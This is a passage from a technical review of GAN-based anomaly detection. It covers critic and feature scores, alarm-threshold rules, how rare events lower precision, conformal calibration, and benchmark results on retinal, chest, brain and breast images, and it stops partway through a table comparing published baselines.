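The critic's score falls with distance from the training items, as steeply as the rule allows. If every training item scores 5, a generated item at a distance of 3 from the nearest one must score 2. This score is much closer to what an anomaly detector needs than a ratio of probabilities, and it does not converge to one half as the generator improves.

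The result applies only to items that the generator can produce. For other items, Han and colleagues state that the critic's value does not affect the training objective. The limit on the rate of change still applies, but it allows the score to either rise or fall with distance. An anomaly at distance 3 that the generator cannot produce could score anywhere from 2 to 8, unless generated items nearby narrow the range. The range widens with distance, so the most extreme anomalies have the least predictable scores. Distance from the training items also makes new normal items look more anomalous, which could cause false alarms if the training set is small.

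Han and colleagues nonetheless give a reason why discriminators and critics often work better than the ideal theory suggests. In practice, generators make mistakes, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, which serve as examples of anomalies. Training lowers the scores of these malformed shirts and may also lower those of real anomalies that resemble them. How well this works depends on which mistakes the generator makes, and the developer does not choose these.

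Critic scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the difference between the critic's average scores for real and generated data, so training doesn't determine where zero falls. Like AnoGAN's score, a critic score therefore means little on its own.

### Features used as a distance

AnoGAN, f-AnoGAN and ALAD compare the discriminator's internal features for an item with those for its reconstruction, rather than using the discriminator's final output. Zenati and colleagues chose this for ALAD because an ideally trained discriminator would do no better than chance, so its output would give no information about the item.

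An anomaly and its reconstruction can both receive a score of exactly one half and still have very different features. The last layer of a typical discriminator computes its raw output as a weighted sum of the features in the layer before it. Two images with different outputs must therefore have different features, but images with the same output can also have different features, because the differences can cancel in the sum.

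Training only requires the discriminator's features to help separate real items from generated ones, so they may not respond to disease or attacks. A feature that detects a typical flaw of the generator, for example, may be useless for finding a lesion. A feature distance also still compares an item with its reconstruction, so it misses any anomaly that the generator reproduces exactly.

### Discriminators retrained on good and bad reconstructions

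Zaheer and colleagues kept the discriminator's output but retrained the discriminator to tell good reconstructions from bad ones. Their generator is an autoencoder that removes noise from images. In the first phase, it trains against a discriminator in the usual way, and the program saves an early, poorly trained copy of the generator. In the second phase, the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains for another 75 steps on the new task.

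The good examples are real images and the finished generator's reconstructions of them. Some bad examples are blurred reconstructions from the early copy. Others are made by averaging the early copy's reconstructions of two unrelated training images and passing the blend through the finished generator, which is meant to imitate the generator's output for unfamiliar images. To check a new image, the detector reconstructs it and raises an alarm if the discriminator rates the reconstruction as bad.

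On the surveillance video, retraining raised AUROC by 5.2 percentage points to 0.981, and performance varied much less with the length of training. The result supports the view that much of the instability comes from the discriminator's original task. However, Zaheer and colleagues trained the first phase for 20 to 30 passes because the unmodified system's performance had peaked highest in that range, so labelled test results still influenced the design.

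The method also works only if anomalies cause visible flaws in their reconstructions, because the final score uses only the reconstruction, not its difference from the original. If the generator replaced a tumour with flawless healthy tissue, the reconstruction error would be large at that spot, but the discriminator would score the image as normal.

### Tests of each score alone and of the two combined

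*TadGAN* (Geiger, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed comparison of scoring methods. It presents a time-series detector with an encoder, a generator and a Wasserstein critic, and tests ten scores on 11 datasets, including spacecraft telemetry, traffic on Yahoo's computing systems and artificial signals. Three of the scores use only reconstruction error. One compares the original and reconstructed curves point by point, another compares the areas under them, and the third first aligns them by *dynamic time warping*, which tolerates small shifts in time.

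The critic's scores and the reconstruction errors have different units, so Geiger and colleagues converted both to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean. They then either added the two with equal weights or multiplied them. The table gives the average F1 over the 11 datasets.

| Reconstruction error | Alone | Added to critic score | Multiplied by critic score |
|---|---|---|---|
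| Point by point | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Area | 0.602 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| Time warping | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.629 |

The critic alone averaged an F1 of 0.290, less than half that of any other score. It was also the least stable. On telemetry from NASA's SMAP satellite it reached 0.672, better than any of the three reconstruction errors alone, but on three other datasets it scored 0.024 or less. Geiger and colleagues found no characteristic shared by the datasets on which it did badly. They suggest that the critic behaves unpredictably on anomalies because it has learned only to separate real stretches of data from generated ones, as the theory would suggest.

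Combining the critic score with a reconstruction error raised the average in all six cases, but by no more than 0.023. Across the six combinations and 11 datasets, the combined score did better than the same reconstruction error alone in 41 of 66 comparisons, worse in 23 and the same in 2. Multiplying the critic score by the time-warping error gave the best average, and Geiger and colleagues recommend it as the safe choice for new data without labels, but it did better than time warping alone on five datasets and worse on five. On one artificial dataset, where almost all the anomalies were single points, every combination did worse than its reconstruction error alone.

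Geiger and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.70 as TadGAN's overall result, but this uses the best of the ten scores for each dataset, a choice that a plant operator without labelled anomalies could not make. If software follows the published formula literally, multiplying two z-scores of −2 also gives the same product as multiplying two of +2, so an exceptionally normal moment could score as high as an anomaly.

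The discriminator's output is usually the weakest score in tests on other data too. On AnoGAN's retinal patches, Schlegl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.72 for the output alone and 0.89 for the full score. With specificity near 90% for both, the output detected 51% of the abnormal patches and the full score detected 73%. Replacing the feature error in the full score with a term based on the discriminator's output lowered the AUROC only to 0.88.

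When Zenati and colleagues compared scores within trained ALAD models, they included the output of the discriminator that supplies ALAD's features.

| Data | Measure | Discriminator output | Better of two pixel-style errors | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | F1 | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.950 |
| Heart-rhythm records | F1 | 0.382 | 0.473 | 0.515 |
| House numbers | AUROC | 0.504 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
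| Everyday photographs | AUROC | 0.540 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The discriminator's output ranked last on all four datasets and did no better than guessing on the house-number images. On network traffic it was close to the other scores, so a discriminator's output can be useful on some data. Feature distance had its clearest advantage over pixel-style error on the heart-rhythm records.

### How developers choose the weights

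A combined score needs a weight for each part, and no theory determines the weights. AnoGAN and EGBAD both give the discriminator's part a weight of only 0.1.

Rafiee Sevyeri and Fevens (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Generative Adversarial Network on Anomaly Detection*, varied this weight from 0 to 1 on microscope images for leukaemia detection. AnoGAN, EGBAD and their own detector all did better when the discriminator's features counted for more, and they settled on weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. For AnoGAN and EGBAD, this nearly reverses the original balance. They suggest that pixel error is more sensitive to flaws in the generated image, some of which don't affect the features. But the dataset had only 260 images, and AnoGAN's AUROC averaged 0.757 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.241, so the exact weights mean little. The experiment is better evidence that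 a weight chosen on one kind of image may not suit another.

Recent designs still set the balance between reconstruction error and the discriminator's output by hand. *SAGEGAN* (Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing, 2026) detects malware by converting program files into images and training a GAN on harmless programs. Its score is the reconstruction error minus the discriminator's logit, with both weights set to 1, but the influence of each part also depends on its scale. Each image contains 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values, so the error would probably dominate if the software adds up the differences, while the logit could dominate if it averages them. Wijayasiri and colleagues also used labelled malware to choose the threshold, and they kept the version of the model with the best validation AUROC, which also requires examples of both classes.

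Converting both parts of the anomaly score to z-scores, as TadGAN does, puts them on the same scale and needs no labels. It does not determine which part should get more weight, because that depends on how each responds to anomalies that the developer does not yet have.

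## Turning a score into an alarm when real events are rare

The developer has to choose a threshold score above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. Some methods for choosing it use only normal data, while others require labelled anomalies, which removes much of the advantage of training only on normal data.

### Common threshold rules

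Many developers set the alarm threshold at a quantile of normal scores. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which presents a detector for networks of connected vehicles, uses the 99th percentile of reconstruction errors on harmless training traffic, so about 1% of that traffic scores above the threshold. The share is usually higher on new harmless traffic, because a model tends to reproduce the items it trained on better than others. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) has the same weakness, because it sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of training errors.

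Calibrating the threshold on held-out normal data removes this bias. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) uses only harmless messages from a car's internal network, split into separate sets for training, validation and threshold calibration. The same procedure gave a threshold of 68 for one car model and 49 for another, so developers need to recalibrate the threshold for each car model.

Another rule sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean score of normal items. The usual number, three, comes from factory control charts. As *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, those charts assume that the data follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. On that assumption, only 0.13% of normal items score above the threshold. But reconstruction errors cannot be negative, and they often have a long upper tail. If they followed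 an exponential distribution, for example, 1.8% of normal items would raise an alarm, about 14 times as many.

Two further rules choose the threshold that performs best on labelled data. One maximises F1, and the other maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Both require labelled anomalies to count misses. *AnoGAN for Tabular Data* (Reddy and Singh, 2024) trained its GAN only on normal readings from ventilation equipment but chose the threshold using the ROC curve, which requires labelled faults. A threshold tuned this way suits the known faults but may not suit others. If it is tuned on the test set, as in some sensor studies, the results are also too optimistic.

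### Precision when anomalies are rare

Whichever rule sets the threshold, precision falls as anomalies become rarer, and a short formula gives the exact relation. Write π for prevalence, s for sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity. Among N items, πN are anomalies, and sπN of these raise an alarm. The other (1 − π)N items are normal, and f(1 − π)N of them raise an alarm. In the ratio of real alarms to all alarms, N cancels:

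$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a network carries one million flows a day (a flow is one exchange of data between two computers) and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate catches 99 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless flows, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The table shows the effect of lowering the false alarm rate while sensitivity stays the same.

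| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Better sensitivity would hardly help. At a false alarm rate of 1%, catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. The formula gives the reason when written as odds, the ratio of real to false alarms:

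$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

If 1 case in 10,000 is a real event, half of the alarms will be real only when the detector's sensitivity (the share of real events it flags) is 9,999 times its false alarm rate (the share of normal cases it flags). Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so the false alarm rate can be at most about 1 in 10,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000,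 only about 2% are. Every anomaly-detection result Axelsson could find dated from the 1990s and had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations and other plants suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

The argument is weaker when one attack affects many items. If an intruder generates hundreds of flows, the detector can miss most of them and still catch the attack. Software can also merge related alarms before an analyst sees them. An alarm with 1% precision still has some value because it raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. A second detector with the same error rates could then check the flagged flows and raise precision to about 50%, but only if its errors were independent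 of the first detector's. Two models trained on the same normal data will probably flag many of the same unusual but harmless flows.

Prevalence also explains why precision in a benchmark can be misleading. The main test set for SAGEGAN, the malware detector described earlier, held 10,820 malicious files and 5,000 harmless ones, so 68% of the files were anomalies. Wijayasiri and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 88%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, precision would be 94% on that test set but 0.7% on a computer where one file in 1,000 is malicious. Precision can be higher in hospitals. In a clinic where one scan in ten shows disease, a detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 92%.

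### Choosing a threshold from costs

A threshold should also reflect what each error costs. If a miss costs c_M and a false alarm costs c_F, the average cost per item is

$$C = \pi\,c_M\,(1-s) + (1-\pi)\,c_F\,f$$

Both s and f change with the threshold, and the best threshold gives the lowest C. The table compares C at three thresholds on the same million flows, using invented error rates and a cost of $10 in analyst time per false alarm.

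| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs $100 | If it costs $1,000 | If it costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 100 | $5,000 | $41,000 | $2,001,000 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | $11,000 | $20,000 | $510,000 |
| Low | 1 | 9,999 | $100,090 | $100,990 | $149,990 |

The threshold with the lowest total cost is different for each cost of a miss. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one catches nine more attacks but adds 8,999 false alarms, or about 1,000 per attack, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. In general, lowering the threshold reduces the total cost as long as each extra anomaly caught brings fewer than c_M / c_F extra false alarms.

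Youden's index assumes a particular ratio of c_M to c_F. Maximising it gives the same threshold as minimising C when π c_M equals (1 − π) c_F. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a developer who uses the index therefore treats one miss as equivalent to 9,999 false alarms, probably without intending to.

Like the rules based on labelled data, the cost formula requires anomalies to test on, because s is unknown without them. An operator without labels can still estimate the false alarm rate from normal data, and can choose a threshold based on how many false alarms analysts have time to check. If they have time for 100 a day among a million daily flows, the operator can set the threshold at the 99.99th percentile of scores on held-out normal data. This limits the analysts' workload, but the number of missed anomalies remains unknown.

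Two designs consider more than the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Maliha and a co-author chose the settings for an intrusion detector, tested on data from a Kia Soul, by stated preferences among the number of false alarms, the share of missed attacks and the time to detection, since a late alarm may do almost as much harm as a miss. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) uses two thresholds and lets the detector abstain when a score falls between them. Someone still has to decide those cases, so the method also keeps the abstention rate as low as possible.

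### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but most of that range is useless when anomalies are rare. In the network example, half of the alarms are real only if the false alarm rate is at most about 0.01%, which is one ten-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. Two detectors could differ in AUROC by only 0.0001 even if one caught every attack within that range and the other caught none.

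Sensitivity at the chosen threshold can also vary much more than AUROC. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested detectors that compare image features from pretrained networks. On one set of images of manufactured surfaces, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.974 but caught only 70.7% of the small defects. Deng repeated the test with three different selections of normal images for building and calibrating the detector. AUROC varied by about 0.006, while sensitivity ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% on the same 33 defects. (The AUROC also covered other types of defect.)

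AUROC and balanced accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Wijayasiri and colleagues tested SAGEGAN on malware from another collection, DIKE, without changing the model or the threshold. AUROC rose from 89.76% to 92.58%, but balanced accuracy fell from 88.19% to 84.52%. The harmless files were the same in both tests, so specificity could not have changed. Since balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, sensitivity must have fallen by twice as much, about 7 percentage points. Someone who compared only the AUROCs would have concluded that the detector worked better on the new malware.

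### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a version of the quantile rule that comes with a proof. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure. The developer trains the detector on one part of the normal data, fixes it, and scores n other normal items that played no part in training. A new item x with score S(x) then receives a p-value:

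$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The symbol # denotes the number of held-out scores S_i that are at least as high as the new one. The detector raises an alarm when p(x) is at most α, the false alarm rate that the operator will accept. With 999 held-out items and α = 1%, for example, it raises an alarm when at most nine held-out scores equal or exceed the new score.

The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the new normal item and the held-out items could swap places without changing the probabilities. The new item is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Its chance of being among the top ten of 1,000 is 1%, and ties can only lower the chance of an alarm. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it applies to reconstruction errors, critic scores or any weighted sum of the two, but it requires the same fixed scoring rule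 for every item. GANomaly's rescaling by the extremes of the test set would break this requirement if the developer rescaled the held-out and new scores separately.

With n normal items, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a strict limit on the false alarm rate requires a large n. At a limit of 0.01%, a detector with fewer than 9,999 normal items could never raise an alarm. A busy network produces that many flows in minutes, but a hospital may not have that many confirmed healthy scans of one type.

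The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 held-out items and α = 1%, the detector raises an alarm when a score is higher than all 99. If the scores have a continuous distribution, there is a 37% chance that the actual false alarm rate for a given set exceeds 1%, and a 14% chance that it exceeds 2%. This matters to a hospital that calibrates once and uses the threshold for years.

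Deng limited this risk with a stricter rule, which uses the actual calibration set to choose a threshold whose false alarm rate is, with 95% confidence, within the target. If none of the n held-out scores falls in the top α of normal scores, even the highest is too low a threshold. This happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this probability to at most 5% requires at least 299 normal items for a 1% target and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 0.01% target in the network example would need about 30,000.

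An average false alarm rate can hide differences among groups. If a tenth of patients have a false alarm rate of 10% and the rest have none, the overall rate is 1%. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026), a study in particle physics, calibrates separately for each energy range so that the bound applies in every range. A hospital could do the same for each scanner, and a network operator for each service. Each group needs its own held-out data, and the developer must know in advance which groups matter.

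### Tests of the false alarm bound

In recent tests, conformal calibration and related methods have mostly kept false alarms within their targets. With 150 held-out images and a target of 10%, Deng measured average false alarm rates between 4.8% and 6.8% for nine combinations of detector and image type. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, the averages were 7.3% and 7.5%. One calibration set there gave a rate of 12.3%, which is above the target, but the guarantee allows a 5% chance of failure. None of these detectors was a GAN, but the proof of the guarantee does not depend on the type of detector.

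Sensitivity varied far more. At the same 10% target, the nine combinations caught between 8.9% and 70.7% of small defects. The bound does not limit misses, and a detector that scored items at random would satisfy it. With α = 1%, such a detector would flag about 1% of normal items and 1% of anomalies.

A low false alarm rate per item can still mean frequent false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets α at 0.1% for a detector of attacks in sensor data. At one reading every 10 seconds, that means about one false alarm every three hours, so a plant with one real fault a month would have about 260 false alarms that month. Successive readings resemble each other, so the false alarms would probably come in bursts. This dependence between readings breaks exchangeability, as does gradual drift in what is normal. A threshold moved to a second hospital also loses its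 guarantee on the false alarm rate if healthy scans there differ from those at the first.

Hennhöfer and colleagues limit the share of alarms that are false by combining conformal p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m items, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k items with the smallest p-values. Here α limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. If every batch produces alarms, a limit of 20% corresponds to an average precision of at least 80%. In a demonstration with a simple non-neural detector on a standard benchmark of space shuttle data, the share of false alarms was 18% against a limit of 20%, and sensitivity was 99%.

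Limiting false alarms is much harder when real events are rare. For 100 of a million flows to raise alarms with the false discovery rate limited to 20%, each of their p-values must be at most 0.00002, which requires at least 49,999 held-out normal flows. *Beyond Validity* (2026) distinguishes the false discovery rate, which is an expected share, from the actual share of false alarms in one batch, which can be higher.

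The bound also does not separate harmful anomalies from harmless ones that were absent from the normal data. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) calibrated a robot monitor on successful demonstrations, but a person walking in the background could still raise an alarm. They added a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to dismiss such alarms. In one soldering example, it removed false alarms but also caused a few misses.

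Limiting misses requires labelled anomalies. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) cites PAC-Wrap, a semi-supervised method that uses some labels to bound the rates of both misses and false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware and Risk-Controlled Identification of Abnormal Parametric Changes* (Basora, Demange-Chryst and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general method, learn-then-test, to valves in space launchers. The user chooses which kind of error to limit, and the method tests candidate thresholds on labelled calibration data to find those that meet the limit with high confidence. The faults came from a physical simulation, so any guarantee about misses applies only to faults like the simulated ones.

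## Benchmark tests on medical images

Researchers usually test medical anomaly detectors on stored images that experts have labelled, and measure how well the detectors' scores separate diseased images from healthy ones. Developers choose the images, the rival methods and often the threshold, so their results may be better than those a hospital would get. Comparisons of many methods under one protocol are stricter, and in the largest, a GAN was neither the best detector nor the worst.

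### Developers' tests on the retina, chest, brain and breast

The table lists five tests by developers of GAN-based detectors. All five are retrospective, meaning the images already existed and no patient's care depended on the result.

| Images | Normal images for training | Test images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT | 1,000,000 patches from 270 scans | 8,192 patches from 20 scans | AUROC 0.89 |
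| Chest X-rays | 6,853 X-rays | 15,221 X-rays, 13,263 of them abnormal | AUROC 0.752 |
| Brain MRI | 1,268 scans | 1,074 scans, 531 of them healthy | AUROC 0.063 to 0.921, depending on the disease and the model |
| Mammograms | 105,948 mammograms | 50 with cancer, 50 normal | AUROC 0.70 |
| Brain CT | 1,180 slices | 26 slices, all abnormal | Median Dice 0.71 for bleeding, 0.43 with tumours included |

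**Retina.** AnoGAN's test patches came from 10 healthy cases and 10 with fluid in the retina. Schlegl and colleagues counted a patch as abnormal if it contained even one pixel that experts had marked as fluid. They picked the threshold that maximised Youden's index on the test patches. Precision at that threshold was 88%. Together with the sensitivity and specificity given earlier, this implies that about 53% of the patches were abnormal. If only 5% had been abnormal, precision would have been about 26%. The labels may have made the detector look slightly worse than it was, because experts had marked only fluid and an alarm on any other kind of lesion counted as false.

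A clinic needs a result for the whole eye, which is harder to get right than a result for one patch. If each healthy scan had 20 patches with independent errors, a specificity of 89% per patch would produce at least one false alarm on about 90% of healthy scans. Errors within one scan are probably related, so the real share would be lower, but the patch-level test does not measure it. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026) report in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review of retinal detectors, that the successor, f-AnoGAN, detected fluid more accurately on the same data. They caution that its developers also used small-scale OCT images, not the full-width scans that clinics use.

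**Chest.** *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs* (Nakao, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2021) used an autoencoding GAN, which adds an encoder and a second discriminator to the usual generator and discriminator. The second discriminator pushes the latent codes of normal images towards a standard bell curve centred on zero. X-rays with codes far from zero are therefore unusual, so the distance can serve as an anomaly score.

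The distance gave the reported AUROC of 0.752. Reconstruction error from the same trained model reached only 0.630, and Nakao and colleagues suggest this was partly because the reconstructions deviated slightly around the outline of the chest. The reported result is therefore weak evidence about the two scores that most GAN-based detectors use. At one threshold, the detector caught 67.2% of abnormal X-rays and raised false alarms on 28.5% of normal ones. Training did require labels, because Nakao and colleagues saved the model after each of 50 passes through the data and kept the version with the best AUROC on a validation set that included 6,631 abnormal images.

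AUROC was 0.838 for lung opacities, the cloudy areas that suggest pneumonia, and 0.704 for all other abnormalities. Part of this difference may come from how the X-rays were made. Radiographers normally send the beam from back to front through a standing patient, but they often send it from front to back when the patient is too ill to stand. In the dataset, 18% of normal X-rays were front-to-back images, compared with 77% of those with opacities and 49% of the other abnormal ones. A detector that used only beam direction would reach an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.77 − 0.18)/2, or about 0.80, for opacities and 0.70 for all abnormal images together.

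Nakao and colleagues' detector did only 0.04 to 0.05 better than that. This does not prove that it relied on the direction, but it did respond to how an image was taken. It gave the highest anomaly scores to X-rays that were rotated or colour-inverted and to off-centre images, mostly of children. A hospital might welcome an alarm on a badly positioned X-ray, but such an alarm does not detect disease. Separate AUROCs for the two directions would help show whether the detector relied on direction.

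**Brain MRI.** *MADGAN* (Han, Rundo and colleagues, 2021) tried to detect diseases that show only as small changes across many slices. It is unrelated to MAD-GAN, which monitors water treatment plants. The generator receives three neighbouring slices of a brain scan and predicts the next three. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the predicted and real slices, averaged over the scan. The researchers trained several versions, some with a pixel-error term in the training objective and some without. The versions also differed in their number of *self-attention modules*, which let the network relate distant parts of an image.

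| Version | Very mild dementia | Moderate dementia | Brain metastases | Various other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention modules | 0.750 | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.618 |
| Seven modules | 0.743 | 0.832 | 0.921 | 0.613 |
| Seven modules, no pixel-error term | 0.727 | 0.894 | 0.063 | 0.436 |

The paper's abstract presents three AUROCs as if they came from one detector, but they come from two versions. The version in the last row scored 0.727 for very mild dementia and 0.894 for late Alzheimer's disease, while the version in the row above scored 0.921 for metastases. When a healthy scan was paired with a scan showing metastases, the version that was best at late Alzheimer's disease gave the healthy scan the higher anomaly score about 94% of the time. A hospital with only healthy scans could not have known which version to install.

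The figure for late Alzheimer's disease also rests on just 10 scans from six people. The metastasis test was larger, with 79 patients and 58 healthy subjects. Han, Rundo and colleagues attribute its good result to how brightly metastases appear after an injection of contrast agent, which they note is unsuitable for screening. On the mixed group of other diseases, which included small strokes, aneurysms and cysts, no version exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 at any stage of training.

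**Mammography.** *Unsupervised anomaly detection with generative adversarial networks in mammography* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trained StyleGAN2, a generator designed for realistic high-resolution images, on mammograms from 22,848 patients, by far the most of any study here. It compared each test mammogram with several close matches that the generator produced from different random starting points. With nine matches, sensitivity was 78% and specificity 52%. If 5 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a detector with those rates would catch about four of the cancers and raise 478 false alarms.

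The test had only 100 mammograms, so these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.80. Park and colleagues tried one, nine and sixteen matches on the same 100 images and found AUROCs of 0.67, 0.70 and 0.68, so nine may have done best by chance. The training set was large, but its normal mammograms came from the healthy breasts of women with cancer in the other breast, and Park and colleagues did not exclude benign masses. They acknowledge that the generator may have learned to reproduce such masses, some of which resemble cancer, and that the detector did not perform well enough for clinical use.

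**Brain CT.** Walluscheck, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial network–based reconstruction of healthy anatomy for anomaly detection*, used Dice, the F1 score over pixels, to measure how well a GAN outlines a lesion. On 15 slices with bleeding, the median Dice was 0.71 when a search found the latent code and 0.66 when an encoder did. A supervised program trained to find brain injuries reached 0.73 on the same slices. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but a test on 15 slices could easily miss one.

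The bleeding test also used prior knowledge of the anomaly. Fresh blood is brighter than brain tissue on CT, so the detector ignored every place where the scan was darker than its reconstruction. Without this rule, on the set that also included tumours, the median fell to 0.43 with the search and 0.30 with the encoder. The search took 110 seconds per slice, against 0.02 seconds for the encoder. Walluscheck and colleagues set the thresholds on separate slices with outlined lesions, which is sound but requires labelled anomalies. Every test slice contained a lesion, so the test does not measure how often the detector would flag a healthy patient.

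The GAN's output was realistic enough to deceive some viewers. In a mixture of 25 real and 25 generated slices, two imaging scientists identified 43% correctly, no better than guessing, while two radiologists identified 79%. But when reconstructing a particular patient's slice, the generator often misplaced the folds of the brain's surface, and some of these differences appeared as anomalies. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the typical (root mean square) error was 0.076 for healthy slices and 0.089 for diseased ones, a small difference for a threshold to separate them.

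### Thirty methods under one protocol

Cai and colleagues removed many of these design differences in their benchmark, MedIAnomaly. They used the same autoencoder for the reconstruction methods where possible and usually reduced images to 64 × 64 pixels. They ran each test three times from different random starts and used no validation set. The test sets contained 1,200 to 2,776 images, 40% to 70% of them abnormal.

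The table gives the average AUROC of seven of the methods. The autoencoder with feature error is the one that uses perceptual loss. The method in the last column extracts features with a network pretrained on everyday photographs and scores them with a simple statistical model of their normal values, so it trains no network on medical images.

| Dataset | f-AnoGAN | GANomaly | Basic autoencoder | Autoencoder with feature error | Denoising network | Diffusion (AutoDDPM) | Pretrained features alone |
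|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, lung opacity | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.675 | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.836 | 0.870 |
| Chest X-rays, 14 kinds of finding | 0.747 | 0.629 | 0.564 | 0.753 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.674 |
| Brain MRI, two types of tumour | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.859 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.927 | 0.972 |
| Retinal photographs, glaucoma | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.790 | 0.856 | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.805 |
| Skin images, other lesions among moles | 0.739 | 0.634 | 0.745 | 0.684 | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.717 |
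| Tissue under the microscope (Camelyon16) | 0.425 | 0.502 | 0.368 | 0.761 | 0.654 | 0.807 | 0.732 |
| Brain MRI, tumours (BraTS2021) | 0.851 | 0.599 | 0.826 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.845 | 0.728 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.746 | 0.686 | 0.690 | 0.820 | 0.758 | 0.796 | 0.785 |

f-AnoGAN did better than the basic autoencoder on five of the seven datasets, and on the chest X-rays with 14 kinds of finding only two of the thirty methods beat it. The GAN is therefore a respectable detector on some images. Its main weakness is inconsistency: AUROC ranges from 0.851 on BraTS2021 to 0.425, worse than guessing, on Camelyon16. GANomaly is less reliable still. It beats f-AnoGAN on one set of brain tumours and scores 0.599 on the other, where plain brightness, with no model at all, reaches 0.668. On the tissue images it is no better than guessing.

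The autoencoder with feature error had the highest mean AUROC of the thirty methods. It matched or beat f-AnoGAN on every dataset except the skin images, without adversarial training. It differs from the basic autoencoder mainly in how it measures error, and that change raised the mean by 0.13. Replacing the basic autoencoder with f-AnoGAN raised the mean by less than half as much and took about 230 times the computation. Developers would probably gain more from improving the error measure than from adding a GAN.

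Some of the AUROCs are hard to interpret even under a common protocol. f-AnoGAN's best result, on BraTS2021, was measured on single slices of brain scans. Slices from the middle of the head show more brain and are also more likely to contain a tumour, so a detector that gave higher scores to slices with more content could appear to detect tumours. For this reason, Cai and colleagues recommend the dataset mainly for testing how well detectors outline tumours, and report the slice-level AUROCs only for reference.

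In the other brain dataset, the tumour images and normal images come partly from different collections, so a detector could score better by recognising the collection. Darkness alone reached an AUROC of 0.804 there, which may reflect such a difference. The lung-opacity images come from the same pneumonia challenge as Nakao and colleagues' X-rays and could share the imbalance in beam direction, unless the sampling removed it. These biases are not specific to GANs, but they make a difference of a few hundredths in AUROC a poor reason to choose one method over another.

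### How weak baselines flattered new detectors

Developers of a new detector usually also train the detectors they compare it with, and the new one looks better if those perform badly. Cai and colleagues compared published results on OCT2017, a widely used set of retinal scans, with those of their own basic autoencoder.

| Method | AUROC on OCT2017 |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as earlier papers quoted it | 0.830 |
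| f-AnoGAN, as earlier papers quoted it | 0.851 |
| GANomaly, as earlier papers quoted it | 0.905 |
| SALAD, a detector proposed in 2021 | 0.964 |
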